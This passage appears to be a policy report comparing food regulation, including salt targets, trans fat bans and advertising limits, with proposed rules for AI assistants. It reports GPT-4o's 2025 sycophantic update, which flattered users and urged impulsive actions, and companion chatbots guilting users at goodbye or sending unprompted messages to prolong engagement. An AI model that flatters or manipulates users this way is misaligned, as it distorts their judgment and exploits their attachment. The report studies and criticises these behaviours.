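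## Changing the product through voluntary targets or legal limits

A company facing a tiered levy can pay it and keep its recipe. Governments can also try to change the recipe directly, by agreeing voluntary targets with companies or by setting a legal limit. Britain chose voluntary targets for salt and sugar. Denmark, New York City and eventually the United States as a whole set legal limits on trans fat and got better results, though trans fat was also much easier to remove than salt or sugar.

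### Britain's salt targets

In 2003, the Food Standards Agency set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* describes the voluntary targets the agency published in 2006 for 85 types of food. According to *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?*, a comparison of British and South African policy, the agency set targets that the less salty products in each category already met, which made it hard for a company to claim that a cut was impossible. The agency also kept its own database of the salt in products and measured the public's intake from urine samples, so it could track progress without relying on companies' reports.

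The early results were good. Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57 percent in breakfast cereals and 25 percent in sweet biscuits. Many large companies reported in 2009 that they had already met the 2010 targets, and the agency set tougher ones for 2012. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) found that daily intake fell by 0.175 grams a year between 2003 and 2007. An education campaign ran at the same time, and the share of adults who said they were trying to eat less salt rose from 34 to 43 percent, so recipe changes may not explain the whole fall.

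Salt intake in England then stopped falling. Queen Mary University of London reports that intake dropped from 9.38 grams a day in 2003 to 7.58 in 2014, then rose to 8.39 by 2018. The official *National Diet and Nutrition Survey* (Ashford, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found no significant change between 2014 and 2018/19. Its use of geometric means, which are less affected by a few very salty diets, may partly explain the disagreement. Either way, adults were still eating 40 percent more salt than the recommended maximum.

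Recipes had largely stopped changing too. *Changes in the salt content of packaged foods sold in supermarkets* (Bandy, Hollowell and colleagues, 2022) matched products to sales figures and found that average salt content fell from 1.04 to 0.99 grams per 100 grams between 2015 and 2020, a drop small enough to be chance. Among the five largest companies in each of nine food categories, the amount of salt sold fell in 26 cases and rose in 19, and because the program was voluntary, the increases brought no penalty.

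In *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues blame a 2011 policy change for slowing the decline in salt intake. That year, a new government gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. Men's daily intake had been falling by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12, but afterward the declines slowed to 0.11 and 0.07. The study projected that the change would lead to 26,000 extra cases of heart disease and stroke and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*.

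That projection assumes intake would otherwise have kept falling at the old rate. It might not have, because companies tend to make the easiest cuts first. In the official trend analysis, the only clear drop came between 2005/06 and 2008/09, at least two years before the policy changed, so the policy change can't be the whole explanation.

### Pledges that companies wrote themselves

The 2011 policy was the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organizations signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Ministers promised faster progress than legislation would bring, at lower cost. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) brings together the results of an independent evaluation. Sixteen of the 21 people on the group overseeing the deal represented major companies or trade bodies. Six health organizations left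 the alcohol network before the launch because they thought industry interests were coming first.

Companies mostly chose pledges to inform and educate people, which cost them little and rarely change what people eat. The food pledges left out price changes, marketing restrictions and cuts in sugar, all of which had stronger evidence behind them. The evaluators judged that the deal might have encouraged 26 percent of the food actions and 11 percent of the alcohol ones, and that companies were probably doing the rest already. One business participant said that 99 percent of a long list of pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway".

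Britain also handled trans fat this way. *An evaluation of a public–private partnership to reduce artificial trans fatty acids* (Knai, James and colleagues, 2017) describes a pledge with two versions, one to remove artificial trans fat and one not to use it. A company that already used none could sign the second without changing anything.

Susan Jebb, an Oxford nutrition professor who chaired the deal's food network, welcomed the evaluation and remained upbeat about the deal, according to Just Food. In 2022, Bandy's team, which included Jebb, recommended requiring large companies to report how much salt they sell.

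In the sugar program that followed, Public Health England asked companies to cut sugar by 20 percent by 2020 in the foods that supply most of children's sugar. The government's final report found that sugar in products sold in shops fell by 3.5 percent. Sugar in drinks covered by the levy fell by 46 percent over the same years. This comparison overstates the levy's advantage, since sweeteners can replace sugar in lemonade far more easily than in a chocolate bar. But companies also missed the target for yogurts and breakfast cereals, which they can reformulate fairly easily, with cuts of around 14 percent.

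The salt program worked in its first years, so ASH's *Killer Tactics 2024* (2024), a campaign report, is too sweeping when it concludes that voluntary partnerships with these industries do not work. Those years stood out because an agency set the targets, checked them independently and tightened them once companies had caught up. The checking has since lapsed. Using diet records, which give lower figures than urine tests, researchers at the University of Oxford (2026) estimate that meeting the 2024 salt targets would have cut average intake from 6.1 to 4.9 grams a day. The next official urine survey will not report until 2029, a minister said in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Food* (2026). That is a decade after the last one.

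### Why banning trans fat worked

Most trans fat in food came from partially hydrogenated oil, which manufacturers make by bubbling hydrogen through vegetable oil to solidify it. The oil was cheap and kept well. But trans fat raises harmful cholesterol and lowers the protective kind, which makes it worse for the heart, gram for gram, than any other common fat.

In 2003, Denmark became the first country to limit industrial trans fat, allowing no more than 2 grams per 100 grams of fat in any food. Restrepo and Rieger estimated in the American Journal of Preventive Medicine in 2016 that the limit prevented about 14 deaths from cardiovascular disease per 100,000 people a year, compared with a weighted mix of similar countries. That estimate seems high, given that Danish companies had already taken most of the trans fat out of margarine in the 1990s, and other differences between the countries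 could explain part of it. The limit clearly changed the food itself, since trans fat almost disappeared from Danish products.

New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants in two stages, in 2007 and 2008. Angell and colleagues (Annals of Internal Medicine, 2012) compared thousands of lunch receipts from fast-food chains before and after the restriction, and found that the trans fat in an average purchase fell from 2.9 grams to 0.5. Several other counties in New York State followed the city. Brandt and colleagues (JAMA Cardiology, 2017) found that, at least three years after the rules began, hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes had fallen 6.2 percent further in counties with restrictions than in counties without them.

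The federal government moved more slowly. It required nutrition labels to list trans fat from 2006, and in 2015 the Food and Drug Administration decided that partially hydrogenated oil was no longer generally recognized as safe, giving companies until 2018 to remove it from most foods. The agency estimated that trans fat consumption had already fallen by 78 percent between 2003 and 2012. Labels, lawsuits and local bans had achieved most of the reduction, and the national ban mainly affected companies that were still using the oil.

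Trans fat was an unusually easy target because it was a single ingredient that laboratories could measure and companies could replace with other oils at modest cost. Most customers couldn't taste the difference, so a company that switched early lost few sales. Laboratories can also measure salt and sugar, but these lack the other advantages. People like both, in varying amounts, and nobody wants a diet without them.

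Sycophancy resembles salt in that users often like it, it comes in degrees, and some agreement is appropriate because users are often right. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye is more like trans fat, because raters can recognize the behavior and the wellness app in De Freitas's study did without it.

### New York's limit on cup size

New York City also tried to limit quantity. In September 2012, its Board of Health voted to stop restaurants, cinemas and street vendors from selling sugary drinks in cups larger than 16 ounces, about half a liter. Customers could still buy two cups or get a refill, but the board assumed that people would accept whatever size they were served. A 2015 Cochrane review supports this assumption with good evidence that people consistently eat and drink more when offered larger portions.

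The cap never took effect. A judge blocked it the day before it was due to start, and in June 2014 the state's highest court ruled against the city by four votes to two. The court held that the board, whose members the mayor appoints, had made a policy choice that belonged to the elected City Council. It did not decide whether the cap would have improved anyone's health. A regulator that wants to limit how assistants behave should therefore first get explicit power to do so from the legislature.

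Gaps in the rule's coverage also damaged it. Convenience stores and supermarkets fell under state rules, so a shop could have kept selling giant sodas next door to a restaurant that could not. A limit that covered companion apps but not general-purpose assistants would have a similar gap.

For an assistant, the closest equivalent to a portion-size limit is a limit on session length. But users don't choose a conversation's length in advance as they choose a drink size. Conversations grow one message at a time, and someone whose session ends can start another. A hard limit would also interrupt a programmer in the middle of fixing a bug. Existing rules for adults mostly require only reminders, such as the one New York requires every three hours.

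A better target would be anything that keeps users talking longer than they intended, such as a companion chatbot asking to say one more thing after the user says goodbye. A rule against such replies would still let people talk for as long as they want, much as the soda cap let them buy a second cup, but it would not interrupt them.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In the best-known attempt to change an assistant quickly, OpenAI was correcting its own mistake. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes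 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Besides the new signal from users' ratings, the update included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they tipped the model into sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was a general effect. A regulator that approved each change separately could have missed the problem in the same way.

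OpenAI's safety checks could block a release, but they mostly looked for harm that malicious users might do. The company had no such test for sycophancy, even though it had discussed the risk and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals were so different from those it wanted. The Responsibility Deal had the same weakness, since a written commitment has little effect when nobody measures compliance before the decision it is meant to guide.

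Users had used that update for only a few days. Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after more protests and petitions. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but at ChatGPT's size that is probably several hundred thousand people.

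*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Most had started with work or study tasks and drifted into personal matters without noticing. The researchers describe how model updates then disrupted relationships people had come to depend on. A sample of 18 is too small to show how common this is, but the protests suggest it isn't rare.

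Food has no real counterpart to this grief, and the removal of partially hydrogenated oil caused none. The nearest lesson comes from salt, which companies reduced in steps so that people's tastes could adjust. Companies probably don't need to phase out sycophancy about facts and quarrels gradually, and they should fix it as soon as they can. But a rule that leads a company to remove a persona someone has confided in for two years should require notice and some help for the people affected.

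### What replaces the missing ingredient

A company that removes something customers like will look for another way to please them. After New York's restaurants stopped using trans fat, saturated fat in the average purchase rose by about 0.55 grams. The change was still an improvement overall, because trans fat fell by 2.4 grams, but it shows why researchers measured both. Makers of yogurts and soft drinks mostly replaced sugar with sweeteners. Sweeteners cut calories, but they do nothing to reduce people's taste for sweetness, and the World Health Organization advised in 2023 against relying on them for weight control.

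Flattery also has substitutes. An assistant can stop praising the user's plan and instead use her name, remember her sister's birthday and ask how the interview went. Some of this is already happening. After users complained that GPT-5 felt cold, OpenAI made it warmer within days of its launch and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. If those tests were right, replacing flattery with warmth was good for users' judgment, because flattery distorts judgment and a human-like style alone does not seem to.

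Limiting sycophancy may not limit users' attachment, because an assistant that is warmer and remembers more could be more honest and still make people more dependent on it. Training for warmth can also bring back some of the sycophancy. According to research that Vecchione and colleagues cite, this happens especially when users reveal that they are vulnerable. A regulator that limits sycophancy should therefore track relationship-seeking and separation distress in the same products, and expect them to rise.

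### What companies have promised since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update. These promises are sensible and address what went wrong, but none of them includes a number that an outsider could check.

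Independent tests give a mixed picture of the results. Even the best models failed more than a quarter of Pulipaka's long conversations. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than an older one on its own sycophancy test. But one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, still often took the user's side in the small outside test on Reddit conflicts. Both results can be accurate, because a company can improve the behavior it measures without improving what outside tests measure.

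Three authors at Georgetown Law criticized OpenAI in November 2025 over figures it published on users in mental distress. The company chose which problems to count, gave little detail about its methods, and warned that later figures might not be comparable. A food company could likewise report steady progress on salt if it chose its own definition of salt each year. The Georgetown authors want companies to keep revenue goals out of safety decisions, publish incident logs, and audit their training data for examples that reward agreement. They doubt that firms will do this voluntarily, since it may cost them money.

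A voluntary program could still be worth trying if it copied the early salt targets. The regulator would run the tests itself and set the first target at a level some assistants have already reached, perhaps a 30 percent failure rate on a test like Pulipaka's, where the two best models would meet it. Once most companies had met the target, the regulator would lower the allowed failure rate. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* argues for supporting voluntary targets with a structure that lets the government move toward compulsion if companies fall short. The program should have a time limit, such as 18 months, after which the target becomes law unless most of the market has met it.

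### China's binding measures

China set legal limits without first trying voluntary targets. In April 2026, five government bodies issued Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools unless these involve such interaction.

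City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text. Article 8 forbids excessively catering to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It separately forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 prohibits services from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

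China's ban on catering to users is closer to a legal prohibition of sycophancy than anything in American law, but it is hard to apply. Read literally, the translated article applies only when catering, dependence and damage to relationships are all present. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reads it more broadly, treating damaged relationships as an alternative to dependence. The text also sets no threshold for "excessively". The article on goals depends on intent, so it doesn't cover unplanned sycophancy.

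Other articles are more precise. The full text requires providers to remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) suggests that this applies only to people who show signs of dependence. Those signs trigger a separate notice that the content comes from an AI. When a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. This is the clearest rule in the measures, and a tester could check it in an afternoon. Providers also need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, and minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

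Providers must file a safety assessment before launch, after major changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, among other things, but according to Just Security it doesn't score emotional dependence separately. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $30,000, which is trivial for a large company. The serious penalty is an order to stop the service. App stores must also refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

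The largest companies responded by removing the product. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down user-created personas on Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, which has 166 million. Tencent had already done so on Yuanbao. The companies kept their general-purpose assistants running. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, built around chatting with characters. Smaller companion apps continued as before.

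Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, interviewed a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when he disappeared. Other users tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old chats to different apps. Just Security reports that some users had lost personas modeled on dead relatives, while some parents of young children were relieved. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes an academic who expects the rules to move companies away from maximizing engagement. That may happen, but the evidence so far shows users moving from large apps to other, sometimes less visible ones.

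A few months is too short a time to judge the measures fairly, and no published study has measured whether dependence fell. But the early response shows that a vague ban with a severe penalty can lead companies to withdraw a feature instead of improving it. A company that can't tell how much catering is excessive has a strong reason to do this, at least if companionship is a small part of its business.

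### Three ways to write a binding rule

One option is to ban named features, as governments did with partially hydrogenated oil. China's rule on leaving a conversation takes this approach, and a legislature could also ban chatbots from claiming that they missed the user or suffer when she is away. Companies know what is prohibited, and a regulator can test for it cheaply. But companies will invent tactics that aren't on the list, so the regulator needs the power to extend it without new legislation. The bigger limitation is that sycophancy isn't a separate feature that engineers can remove from a model the way a baker changes the oil, because the same tendency to go along with the user also produces appropriate agreement.

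A cap on measured behavior fits sycophancy better. Denmark's limit on trans fat was a cap. Britain's salt targets set both an average for each category of food and a maximum for individual products, so that many mild soups couldn't offset a few very salty ones. Assistants likewise need both an overall limit and a separate maximum for each group of users. If a regulator runs 900 test conversations with ordinary users and 100 with users in a crisis, and the assistant fails 20 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, its overall failure rate is 24 percent. It would pass a 30 percent overall cap despite failing most of the users in a crisis, who most need an honest answer.

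A legal cap has to be looser than a voluntary target, at least at first, because a company that exceeds it may have to withdraw its product. A regulator could start by removing only the worst assistants from the market and rely on grades or a levy to improve the rest. It should also give companies a short period to fix an assistant that fails, since giving the model better instructions is sometimes enough to reduce sycophancy a great deal.

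The third option is to bar companies from training on engagement metrics, such as time spent or return visits. This is attractive because it addresses the incentive, and a company could comply without changing anything users value. But it would not have covered the training signal that OpenAI blamed in April 2025, which was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These record whether someone liked an answer, not how long they stayed. Extending the ban to ratings would discard useful information, since, as OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

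Return visits did influence that release, but at a later stage, when the company compared candidate versions. A useful rule would therefore have to cover both training and the choice of which model to release, and inspectors would have to read internal records to enforce it. Even then, executives who want more daily users could pick the version that brings users back more often and give another reason for choosing it.

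A more practical version would require companies to record every signal they use in training and in release decisions, and to show these records to the regulator when an assistant fails a behavioral test, to help find the cause. Of the three options, regulators could ban manipulative farewells immediately, because the behavior is easy to recognize and users would lose nothing they asked for. A cap on sycophancy and a levy should both wait until about a year of test results has been published.

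## Restricting marketing and placement, and protecting children

Governments can also limit how often people encounter a product without changing it. For food, this means restricting where companies advertise and where shops and schools offer unhealthy products. Developers of AI assistants make comparable choices when they decide whether a chatbot comes preinstalled on phones, sends notifications or remembers earlier conversations.

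### London's advertising ban

On February 25, 2019, London banned advertisements for unhealthy food across its public transport network, which accounts for 40 percent of spending on outdoor advertising in the city. The ban covers products that fail the UK's nutrient profile model. *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement* (Yau, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compared grocery purchases by 977 London households with those by 993 households in the north of England. It estimates that over the next ten months, London households bought 1,001 fewer calories a week (6.7 percent) from unhealthy products than they would have without the ban.

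The size of that effect is open to dispute because the unadjusted averages barely changed. The table shows weekly calories from unhealthy products per household.

| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 14,200 | 13,991 | −1.5% |
| North of England | 15,777 | 15,697 | −0.5% |

Purchases fell by about 130 calories more in London than in the north, roughly an eighth of the published estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on the statistical model, which adjusts for seasons and festivals and assumes that London's trend over the previous 36 weeks would have continued. Yau and colleagues say the underlying trend in purchases was upward in both regions and the ban slowed the rise. They estimate that calories from chocolate and sweets were 19 percent lower than expected, although London's average purchases of these rose by 3 percent.

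Some details support the estimate. When the researchers tested a false start date five months before the ban, they found no effect. Purchases of sugary drinks didn't fall, which makes sense because drinks companies could advertise their diet versions instead, while chocolate makers had no healthier product to promote. But the estimated cut in sugar, 81 grams per household per week, is ten times what Rogers and colleagues found for the soft drinks levy. Even if their study understated the levy's effect, it is hard to believe that removing posters achieved so much more than changing the recipes of most soft drinks.

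Bristol tried a similar ban on council-owned sites, mostly bus stops. Buckland, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the changes in household purchases of foods and drinks*, found no sign that it reduced purchases of unhealthy products. Calories purchased from these products were 6.1 percent higher than expected, with a margin of error from 0.7 percent lower to 12.9 percent higher. The council owns only about 30 percent of the city's outdoor advertising space, so people may have seen nearly as many ads as before. The sample included only 217 Bristol households, and the baseline began during the pandemic, when people were eating at home more. Still, the margin of error rules out a reduction as large as London's. A broad outdoor ban probably reduces purchases of chocolate and sweets by less than the headline figure, and a narrow one may have no effect.

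### Shop layouts and the 2026 advertising limits

Since October 2022, England has barred larger shops from displaying many unhealthy products at entrances, checkouts and the ends of aisles. The rules also apply to websites, so a supermarket can't promote biscuits on its home page or checkout page. Researchers at the University of Leeds reported in 2025 that major supermarkets sold about two million fewer restricted items a day after the rules began, or about one fewer per person in England per month.

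In an earlier study, Ejlerskov and colleagues (PLOS Medicine, 2018) found a similar effect when British supermarket chains chose to remove sweets, chocolate and crisps from their checkouts. Households' purchases of small packs of these foods fell by 17 percent immediately and were still about 15 percent lower a year later. The same chocolate was still on sale a few aisles away, but many shoppers evidently didn't go and get it.

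On January 5, 2026, the UK began banning television advertisements for less healthy food between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and paid online advertisements at any hour. The ban exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees and brand advertising that doesn't identify a less healthy product. A chocolate company can therefore show its logo but not a chocolate bar. Yau and colleagues cite a model predicting that the television ban would cut children's intake by 9 calories a day and reduce the number of children with obesity by 40,000. The exemption for brand advertising makes those effects less likely, because drinks brands kept advertising in London and purchases of sugary drinks did not fall.

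Companies may also move their spending to places the rules don't cover, such as billboards. They did something similar after 2007, when the UK restricted junk food ads during children's television programs. The regulator, Ofcom, estimated that children saw 34 percent fewer of these ads. But independent researchers found that companies had moved ads to programs with mixed audiences, so children's total exposure didn't change and the whole population's exposure rose. The evidence conflicts, though, because another study cited by Yau and colleagues found that families bought less unhealthy food after the 2007 rules.

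### What companies pledged

Major food companies in the United States jointly and voluntarily pledged in 2006 to limit advertising to children, and companies in the European Union followed in 2007. Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, in a 2013 review in Obesity Reviews, found that industry-sponsored reports showed very high compliance with such codes, while independent studies showed that children still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food. Kunkel and colleagues (American Journal of Preventive Medicine, 2015) found that about 80 percent of the foods advertised to American children on television in 2013 were in the least healthy category, a similar share to that before the pledge took effect.

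Both can be true, because companies wrote the definitions they complied with. Under the British industry's code, outdoor ads for unhealthy food should not target an audience in which more than 25 percent are under 16, according to *Corporate political activity in the context of unhealthy food advertising restrictions*. Just over a fifth of Londoners are under 18, so the audience for ads on an ordinary London bus would never reach that threshold, even though nearly 80 percent of Londoners aged 11 to 15 took a bus at least weekly in 2012. A company could therefore comply with the code while most of the city's children saw its ads.

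AI companies could make equally empty promises. A provider might pledge not to market companion chatbots to children but count only advertising on children's websites, while its chatbot appears at the top of every teenager's messaging app. A regulator should ask how many minors an assistant reaches, regardless of the company's stated target audience.

### School food, and what children ate elsewhere

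Schools can control placement more tightly than shops, because they decide what is on sale for six or seven hours a day. Micha and colleagues (PLOS ONE, 2018) pooled studies of school food policies and found that standards for snacks and drinks sold outside regular meals cut children's intake of sugary drinks by 0.18 servings a day. Total calorie intake showed no clear change, though few studies had measured it.

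Children can make up for a school ban on sugary drinks by drinking more of them elsewhere. Taber and colleagues (Archives of Pediatrics & Adolescent Medicine, 2012) studied students in 40 American states. Where states banned all sugary drinks from middle schools, students bought fewer of them at school than students in other states did, but drank about as many overall. Other differences between the states may have hidden a small benefit.

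Changing the meals themselves may work better. Kenney and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2020) studied the stricter school meal standards that followed a 2010 federal law. They found no significant change in obesity trends among American children overall, but estimated that obesity among poor children would have been 47 percent higher by 2018 without the law. That estimate seems too large to take literally, but it makes sense that the benefit went to the children who depend most on school meals, because they are less able to replace them.

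A school that blocks chatbots on its network should expect the result Taber found for drinks, because students will use their own phones or wait until they get home. Most emotional conversations probably happen in the evening, when a school rule has no effect.

### Notifications, memory and other defaults

The closest equivalent of a checkout display is a chatbot inside an app that people already use, because the company doesn't have to persuade them to download it. In 2023, Snapchat pinned its chatbot, My AI, to the top of users' chat lists, and at first only paying subscribers could remove it. Meta later added an assistant to WhatsApp with a button that users couldn't switch off.

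Unlike shop displays, notifications and unprompted messages reach people who are doing something else. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customizable chatbots to message users first. A bot could follow up within 14 days if the user had started a conversation and sent at least five messages. Someone who mentioned a breakup on Monday might get a message on Thursday asking how she was feeling. A friend might send the same message, but the company also benefits when she returns to the chat.

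Follow-up questions prolong conversations. Some are necessary, such as asking which country a tax question concerns. Others come after the assistant has fully answered the request, much like a waiter offering dessert. A tester could give an assistant several hundred simple tasks and count how often it invites the user to continue after completing one.

Memory makes separate conversations feel like a relationship. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on users' past conversations, and people who didn't want this generally had to turn it off. Memory also saves a programmer from describing her project every morning. A sensible default might therefore be to keep memory on for work and preferences, but have the assistant ask before drawing on someone's grief or relationship problems in a later conversation.

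Companies value defaults highly. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, even though users could change it in seconds. Defaults also affect food choices. Restaurants at Walt Disney World made healthier side dishes and drinks the default in children's meals, but families could still get fries and soda by asking. Customers kept the healthier side dish about half the time and the healthier drink about two thirds of the time, Peters and colleagues reported in 2016.

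For assistants, defaults may well matter more than advertising. Food companies advertise to persuade people to keep buying their products, often over dozens of similar ones. More than a billion people already use ChatGPT, many for free, and an outdoor advertising ban would hardly affect how they use it. Defaults apply inside the product every day. Shi and colleagues argue that most people drift into emotional conversations while doing something else, so defaults could also start an emotional habit that nobody chose.

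This argument relies on analogy. The trials of relationship-seeking and sycophancy varied how assistants replied and did not test whether notifications or memory increase dependence. A provider could test this in a month by randomly switching these features off for some users and surveying both groups. A regulator could require that experiment before writing permanent rules, and in the meantime require companies to leave notifications and unprompted personal messages off by default. This would inconvenience users very little, because anyone who wants a daily check-in could turn it on.

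### How young people use chatbots

Children have taken up assistants quickly, often without their parents noticing. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 percent used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26 percent based on parents' answers. In the same age group, 16 percent regularly used AI companions and 23 percent regularly used AI built into social media, although most of these services don't allow children under 13. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14 percent said they confided in it.

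Many teenagers also said they spent more time on these tools than they wanted to, including 59 percent of companion users, 57 percent of those using AI in social media and 45 percent of those using general-purpose assistants. The difference fits the idea that design and placement matter, but different kinds of teenagers choose different tools. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38 percent of all teenagers surveyed. As Galissaire notes, unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

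### New York's twelve restricted features

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Whereas the state's earlier companion law relies on notices and crisis procedures, this one restricts the product itself. The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars companies from giving minors an assistant that does any of the following:

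- (a) suggests that it is human, is alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character
- (b) claims or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- (c) offers personal opinions or makes emotional appeals, whether or not the user asked
- (d) flatters the user or is sycophantic
- (e) brings up the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response
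- (f) uses health or personal information that the user disclosed more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
- (g) deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
- (h) has other features, listed by the attorney general in regulations, that simulate companionship or deceive minors
- (i) promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- (j) encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults
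- (k) puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
- (l) produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, including general-purpose assistants. It exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools only if they can't respond on other topics. The law would therefore probably cover a homework helper that also answers "I'm stressed about tomorrow". The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would cover tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools that pose none of the dangers of companions.

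Several items are vague. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." If a 15-year-old asks whether her essay is any good, praise might count as flattery and criticism as a personal opinion. A company could reduce the risk by having its chatbot compare the essay with the teacher's marking criteria, which may be better feedback anyway, but it can't be sure that the attorney general would consider this compliant.

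The law also sets no acceptable failure rate. It refers to features that produce the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction, and a consultant warns in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) that one unexpected answer might be enough to violate it. Even the best models in Pulipaka's test were sometimes sycophantic, so no provider can promise that its assistant will never flatter a teenager. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each answer separately, 1,000 flattering replies could cost $25 million. China's experience suggests that some companies will respond by withdrawing features instead of improving them.

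The law is broad, but it doesn't mention notifications or preinstalled chatbots. Its ban on emotional appeals probably covers a companion that makes a child feel guilty for leaving, but it may not cover one that hints it has one more thing to tell her, the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas's experiment. Item (k) restricts engagement optimization only when it overrides safety guardrails, so it does little to limit companies whose guardrails are weak.

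### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

The European Commission's KIDS Act, proposed on September 17, 2026, deals more directly with placement. As Roeingh describes it, Article 14 would bar social networks, video-sharing platforms and games from activating a built-in chatbot automatically or displaying it prominently to minors, and from encouraging minors to use it. They would also have to make it easy to opt out. This is the closest equivalent for assistants to rules that keep unhealthy food away from checkouts. It would have applied to a chatbot pinned to the top of a child's chat list, though apparently not to an assistant preinstalled on a phone.

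Article 14 bans features likely to create emotional dependency. By default, it also stops assistants from using information from a minor's previous conversations. Providers must assess risks before launch and monitor them afterward, although micro and small companies are exempt from the monitoring. Roeingh points out that the article doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, so inspectors might struggle to trace the cause of a failure.

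Children under 13 could use chatbots only through parental tools, whereas the Act would generally bar them from holding social media accounts. Members of the European Parliament had wanted a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent, according to the Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. Experts advising the Commission recommended no unsupervised access under 13, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). The Commission's choice follows the experts' advice fairly closely, but it depends on parents, who often don't know what their children use. In the French survey, 42 percent of parents said they had no support in guiding their children's use of AI.

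EU guidelines from July 2025 already recommend making minors' accounts on online platforms private by default, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). The KIDS Act is still a proposal. The public could comment on it until November 26, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, and Parliament and the member states can still change it.

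### Forgetting a child who is at risk

Limits on memory can conflict with safety. Suppose a 14-year-old tells an assistant one evening that she wants to die. The next afternoon she opens a new conversation and asks how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. An assistant that remembers the first conversation should recognize an emergency, while one that doesn't may treat this as a homework question. Such cases won't be rare at the scale of these products. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) calculate in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, using OpenAI's figures, that ChatGPT has more than a million conversations a week involving suicidal thoughts.

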